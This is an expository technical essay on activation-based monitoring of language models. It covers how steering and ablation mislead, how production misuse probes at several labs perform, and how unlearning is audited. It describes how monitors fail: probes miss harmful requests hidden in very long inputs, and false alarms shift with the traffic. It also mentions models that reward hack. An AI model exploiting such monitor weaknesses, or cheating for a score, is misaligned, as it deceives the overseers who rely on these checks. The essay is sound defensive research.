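Some purposes don't require the network to use the component. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) distinguishes naming a feature, which requires only that it be on when the concept is true, from steering it to test whether the model uses it. A feature that reliably turns on when a robot's gripper closes on the wrong bowl is useful for detecting that mistake, even if nothing later in the network uses the feature. The same is true of monitors for deployed language models.

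To explain why the network acted as it did, or to change its behaviour by changing the component, we need evidence that the network uses the component. This evidence also has some value when we only want to detect the concept. If the network relies on the component, further training that preserves the behaviour is somewhat more likely to preserve the component too. An unused component could change during that training without any visible change in what the network does.

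### How steering and ablation can mislead

An intervention such as ablation, which sets a component to zero or to its average and measures the damage, can miss a component that the network uses when other components carry the same information. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed individual neurons that respond to French text. This raised the prediction loss on French by 8% on average in the smallest Pythia model, but by only 0.2% in a model with about 44 times as many neurons. An effect that small could mean that the neuron does little, or that many others do the same job.

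Steering can also fail when a concept's values lie along a curve, because pushing one feature moves the activations off the curve. Bhalla and colleagues instead moved activations step by step from the average for one value to the average for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday, and the model's answers changed smoothly. A researcher who had tried only a single feature might have concluded that the model didn't use the concept.

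An intervention can also succeed through a mechanism that the network never normally uses. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* how easily interventions produce unnatural activations. For example, if the natural values of two neurons fill a circle, combining one neuron's value from one run with the other's from a second run can give a point 1.4 times as far from the centre as any natural one. They found unnatural activations with several common intervention methods. Some are harmless because the difference does not affect later layers, but others could activate pathways that are inactive on ordinary inputs.

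Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting silent pathways in four language models. The pathways never activated on the test prompts, so the models' answers were unchanged. They then intervened on the activations to switch "he" to "she" or a singular verb to a plural one, and checked whether each success disappeared when they removed the pathways. One method learns the direction that best switches the answer. On the "he" and "she" task, between 81% and 100% of that method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways when these were of a kind that pushes single units outside their normal range.

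Checking that the changed activations look natural did not expose the problem. On the same task, distance to the nearest natural activation did worse than chance at identifying successes that relied on a planted pathway, with average AUCs from 0.21 to 0.46. Liu and Chen got better results by forcing later neurons back into their normal range and measuring how much of the effect disappeared. That test was much less reliable when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination of activations was unusual.

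How often this happens in ordinary models is less clear. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did in one setting, where the search could not use the directions that most plausibly carry the real signal. The danger therefore seems greatest when a researcher optimises an intervention until it works.

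*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a study of how models state their certainty, is an example of a careful check. It reports that the changed activations in Gemma 3 stayed within the range of natural variation, so general disruption is an unlikely explanation. Liu and Chen's results show that this alone can't establish that the model reached its answer in the normal way. The study's stronger evidence is that five techniques that disturb the network in different ways identified the same location. A single hidden pathway is unlikely to have produced the same false result in all five.

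## What the measures imply for monitoring dangerous capabilities

A company that wants to catch people using its model for cyberattacks needs a detector that flags harmful requests and rarely flags anything else, even if nobody understands how the model works inside. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know whether it has a dangerous ability that nobody has yet seen it use. Researchers use dependence scores for both tasks, but a score that is adequate for one can be almost worthless for the other.

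### The detector in real traffic

Suppose a service uses the detector to flag texts for human review. The detector stays the same, and only the share of texts with the concept changes:

| Score of the detector | 50% | 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False alarm rate | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| AUC | 0.895 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| Precision | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.0008 |
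| Pearson correlation | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.025 |
| Mutual information, as a share of the label's entropy | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.25 |

At the lowest prevalence, 100 of every 10 million texts contain the concept. The detector fires on 80 of them and on about 100,000 others, so about one flag in 1,250 is a real case. Each firing multiplies the odds that the concept is present by the ratio of the hit rate to the false alarm rate. This detector's ratio is 80, which raises odds of 1 to 99 to nearly even (80 to 99) but raises odds of 1 to 99,999 to only about 1 to 1,250.

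The hit rate, the false alarm rate and AUC describe the component alone, because they don't depend on how many texts are in each group, whereas precision, correlation and mutual information also vary with the mix of texts in the traffic.

AUC's stability alone does not make it a safe choice, because AUC can also barely change when a detector improves greatly. If an engineer cut the detector's false alarms 1,250-fold without losing any hits, half of all flags at the lowest prevalence would be correct. The correlation would rise from 0.025 to 0.63, but AUC would rise only from 0.895 to 0.900.

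Correlation does reflect the improvement, but correlation is hard to measure directly because, when the concept appears in one in 100,000 texts, about nine in ten random samples of 10,000 texts contain no example of it. A researcher therefore has to measure the hit rate on a collection of harmful texts and the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic, using the same threshold for both. For a component that either fires or does not, those two rates and an assumed prevalence determine every score in the table. Researchers therefore need to report the false alarm rate alongside a monitor's dependence score.

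The false alarm rate is the easier of the two to measure in deployment. When harmful texts are rare, it almost equals the share of all traffic that the monitor flags, so it can be estimated without labels. Before deployment, if a monitor raises no false alarms on *n* harmless texts, the 95% upper confidence bound on its true rate is about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below one in 100,000 requires about 300,000 harmless texts.

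Even a component's false alarm rate can change when the harmless texts change. The topic component fires on 9% of the harmless texts because 9% of them are about its subject. On a forum devoted to that subject, its false alarm rate would be 100%.

### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash at one layer near the middle of the network. Harmful cybersecurity requests are hard to detect because they closely resemble questions from people who defend computer systems.

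Each probe scores every token and then combines the scores into one number for the whole input. The designs differ mainly in how they combine them:

- The mean linear probe averages a weighted sum of activations over all tokens.
- The moving-average probe smooths the same sums along the text and takes the highest smoothed value.
- The attention probe passes each activation through a small network and takes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the activations.
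- MultiMax, a new design, takes the highest token score instead of an average.
- The rolling-window probe, also new, takes weighted averages over every run of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

With one exception, the probes learned only from short inputs. The tests also included very long ones, which the researchers made by surrounding a request with computer code. The harmless long inputs averaged over 900,000 tokens. Here are some of the error rates, in percent, with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself as a prompted classifier for comparison:

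| Monitor | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, harmless security questions | False alarms, ordinary long inputs | Misses, short inputs | Misses, long inputs | Misses, conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean linear probe | 1.1 | 11.4 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 63.3 |
| Moving-average probe | 1.0 | 16.8 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 10.1 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 |
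| Rolling-window probe | 0.7 | 6.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 26.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 14.1 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 13.5 |

The attention probe looks about as good as the rolling-window probe on short inputs, but it misses nearly nine in ten harmful requests on long ones. A 90-token request is one ten-thousandth of a 900,000-token input, so it barely changes a plain average. Learned weights help only a little, because hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens each still get some weight.

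Taking the maximum solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely, because each token is another chance for one, as each component was in a search of a whole network. One version of MultiMax missed none of the harmful long inputs but flagged 82% of the ordinary ones. The rolling-window probe compromises by averaging over ten tokens before taking the maximum, so a single odd token is less likely to trigger the alarm. Training the attention probe on long inputs also worked, with a 1.3% miss rate, but took 22 times the resources. An automated search through about 2,500 designs produced a probe that also takes maxima and has similar accuracy to the rolling-window probe.

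To set thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as the miss rate. When harmful requests are rare, this weighting still treats a single miss as much worse than a single false alarm. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, for example, it implies that a miss is as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

The rolling-window probe's hit rate on short inputs is about 130 times its false alarm rate on ordinary ones. If one prompt in 100,000 is harmful, only about one flag in 770 would be correct, far too few for the probe to block requests by itself. Kramár and colleagues therefore tested a cascade, in which the probe's result is used for clear cases and a language model checks the uncertain ones. Passing on about 8% of inputs gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, and a cascade could beat Flash at about a fiftieth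 of its cost. The saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy, because the error bars are wide and mostly overlap. The work informed the misuse probes that Google DeepMind has put into user-facing versions of Gemini.

### Probes at other laboratories

Anthropic arrived at a similar arrangement. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reported that linear probes performed as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, while adding almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a full system for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe screens every exchange, and a second stage combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on production traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of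 exchanges, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system, and used a fortieth of the computation needed to run one large classifier on every exchange.

A flag rate of 0.05% is low enough to be practical, but if one exchange in 100,000 were harmful and the system caught every harmful exchange, only one flag in 50 would be correct.

OpenAI uses probes to monitor its own agents for misaligned behaviour. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0", followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and people. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) had already combined probes with monitors that need more compute, on the open model Llama-3.3-70B.

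The most detailed figures on false alarms come from the company Reflection AI. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a small recurrent network, which updates a running summary at every token, on the activations of the company's model Beam. A language model had divided agents' work sessions into over a million labelled chunks, each covering one request, action or explanation. The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set, then left it alone:

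| Harmless sessions | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Coding sessions from real users | 0.56% |
| Synthetic sessions | 2.5% |
| Deployment data | 6.9% |
| First vendor's data | 9.6% |
| Second vendor's data | 19.3% |

The last figure has a standard error of nearly nine points, but even excluding that figure, the rates differ 17-fold at one threshold. A single false alarm rate for this probe would be misleading without a description of the traffic.

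At the same threshold, the probe detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, while Kimi K3, a language model that read the text, detected 72.7%. For whole sessions, the probe detected 94.1% and Kimi K3 detected 92.6%, with similar false alarm rates. The probe's advantage is therefore mostly in locating the harm within a session. Alfano and colleagues also trained matched probes on one label per session. Those probes were slightly better at ranking sessions but far worse at finding the harmful chunks.

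The problem calculated for the detector's AUC also appeared in a test on isolated requests. The probe had the highest AUC of all the monitors, 0.962 against 0.948 for Kimi K3, so anyone choosing by AUC would have picked it. At thresholds meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 68% of the harmful requests and flagged 15 of 750 harmless ones, while Kimi K3 caught 58% and flagged one. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, about one in 3,000 of the probe's flags would be correct, compared with one in 230 of Kimi K3's. The Kimi K3 figure depends on a single false alarm, so it could be badly off, but all three language models in the test did better than the probe when the comparison covered only false alarm rates below 10%.

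### Presence and absence

Whether a model has a dangerous ability is harder to establish, partly because an ability is not a concept label. A component that tracks dangerous chemistry shows that the model recognises the subject. A model also needs to recognise the subject to refuse requests about it, so a high score is weak evidence that the model could carry out a synthesis. Labels that mark specialist statements as true or false would come closer to measuring ability. If a probe trained on some facts can separate true from false statements about others, the model probably holds knowledge that the probe did not supply.

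Mutual information without a limit on the probe can't show whether a model has a dangerous capability. The correct answer is a fixed function of the question, so even a network with random weights can carry all the information about the answer. A useful claim about ability has to concern what a limited probe can extract or what the model can do.

With suitable labels, a high score that survives the checks for chance and confounding is evidence that the knowledge is present. A low score is evidence that it is absent only if the measure could have detected the knowledge. Correlation misses the signed component, and any score computed on one component at a time misses the hidden pair. A probe gives only a lower bound on information, so a bound of zero is consistent with any amount of information in the layer. A small sample can also miss a unit's response to a concept. If a unit fires on 5%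 of the texts with a concept, there is a 36% chance that it fires on none of 20 such texts.

Unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model, makes a good test case because the knowledge was there beforehand. Developers usually judge it by whether the model still gives the answers. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, instead trained linear probes on the model's activations to tell whether a text belonged to the set the model was supposed to forget. The texts came from two standard tests, which cover invented author profiles, news articles and Harry Potter. The probes still succeeded after every major unlearning method the researchers tried.

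To relate a probe's error rate to mutual information, Goel and colleagues cite Fano's inequality in the form

error rate ≥ (H(Y) − I(Y; Z) − log 2) / log 2

where Z is the layer's activations. For a yes-or-no label, H(Y) is at most log 2, so the right-hand side is never above zero and the inequality says nothing. The version for two classes is more useful:

I(Y; Z) ≥ H(Y) − h(error rate)

If a probe predicts a balanced binary label with error rate e, the layer carries at least 1 − h(e) bits about that label, where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. For a probe that is wrong 10% of the time, this lower bound is 0.53 bits.

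Their label also needs care because it records whether a text is in the forget set, and a network that never trained on that text might still tell an invented author's name from other names. The fair comparison is the same probe on a model trained from the start without those texts. Their more informative finding is that "residual knowledge", the information about membership shared by the models before and after unlearning, increases with a model's susceptibility to attacks that reconstruct the forgotten data.

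The paper estimates residual knowledge by training one logistic probe on each model and making the two probes agree. The result is a lower bound, so the paper is right to call a high value a red flag. A value near zero can't certify successful unlearning, although the paper suggests it might, because unlearning could have moved the information into a form that a logistic probe can't read.

Work on hazardous knowledge also suggests that a model's failure to answer is poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) used multiple-choice questions to test the removal of biological, chemical and cyber knowledge. Existing methods failed once the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits, and the paper warns people who rely on unlearning for safety certification. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that models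 often stop answering because unlearning disrupts their focus on key words, and that emphasising those words in the prompt can restore the answers. When removal went deeper, general performance collapsed.

Removing hazardous knowledge may still be possible. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, argue that earlier methods failed because they targeted overly general representations. After an attempt to restore the knowledge, their more selective method had lowered accuracy on hazardous facts over 30 times as much as the best alternative. This is much stronger evidence of removal than a model's refusal to answer, but it covers only the restoration methods they tried.

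A claim that a model no longer contains dangerous knowledge has to state what the researcher looked for, which probes they used, and how many examples they had. A search can also find nothing because it was inadequate, so the claim is more convincing if the same procedure found the knowledge before the attempt to remove it and also detects a weak signal that the researcher deliberately plants in the activations.

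### What each measure permits a designer to claim

| Measure | A high score supports | A low score supports | Necessary check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | The average activation differs when the concept is present | The averages are similar, or the concept is rare | Recompute for the expected prevalence, and also with the activation's squared distance from its average |
| AUC | The component ranks texts with the concept above others | It does not rank them higher | False alarm rate at the threshold in use |
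| Mutual information | Some dependence, in either direction and of any shape | No dependence large enough to stand out in this sample | Scores on shuffled labels |
| Probe, or usable information | This kind of probe can extract at least this much | This kind of probe could not learn it from these examples | New documents, a control task and a stronger probe |
| Distance correlation, HSIC and CKA | Some dependence, if the kernel is suitable | Little, if the concept is rare or the score covers a whole layer | Shuffled labels, several bandwidths and debiased estimates |
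| MIC | Some dependence | Almost nothing for a rare concept, since the maximum is so low | Shuffled labels, with the full grid search each time |
| Chatterjee's coefficient | The activation comes close to determining the label | Dependence is not strong, but may exist | A more powerful test |

Each high score in the table needs to be compared with the component's scores for related concepts. Several components may encode a concept together even if each one scores low on its own.

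For flagging, a designer can work through the table in order, using correlation or AUC to find candidate components quickly and then a probe to combine them. After that, the hit rate and false alarm rate matter more than any dependence score. For judging ability, the more general measures are worth the extra effort because the dangerous mistake is missing a signal.

### Does the network have to use the component?

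Some researchers would judge a monitor only by how well it detects its target. The laboratories mostly chose their probes by comparing error rates. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) likewise recommends probes on sparse autoencoder features over probes on raw activations when computation is limited, because the sparse autoencoder probes detected better. The best argument for this view is that a separate language model reading the text is a good monitor, although it uses no component of the monitored network. It would be strange to require causal evidence for a probe but not for that language model.

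The opposing view is that error rates describe a monitor's performance only on the traffic collected, and that a monitor should detect something the network relies on. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) leans toward this view. Goodfire, an interpretability company, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model cheats to get a high score, and built probes to detect that signal. But a signal can accompany cheating without causing it, and the components that detect a concept are often not the ones that control behaviour, so this finding is evidence only that the signal tracks cheating.

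The failures in deployment so far give only limited support to the demand for causal evidence. The Gemini probes failed on long inputs because of how they combined token scores, and the remedy was to combine them differently. Showing that the network used the direction would not have revealed the problem. The false alarms on the vendors' data depend on which harmless texts resemble harmful ones, so it would help to know what the probe responds to. A designer who knows that a component tracks the subject rather than the danger can predict that it will flag chemistry students. The designer can learn what the component tracks from well-chosen comparison texts, without any intervention.

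Detection on realistic traffic seems to be the right standard for a monitor used for flagging. Evidence that the network uses the information the monitor reads is a modest reason to expect the monitor to keep working after the model is trained further. Such evidence matters much more when judging whether the network has an ability, because an ability is something the network can do. Information that only an outside probe can read is not enough, although a little further training might be enough for the network to start using it.
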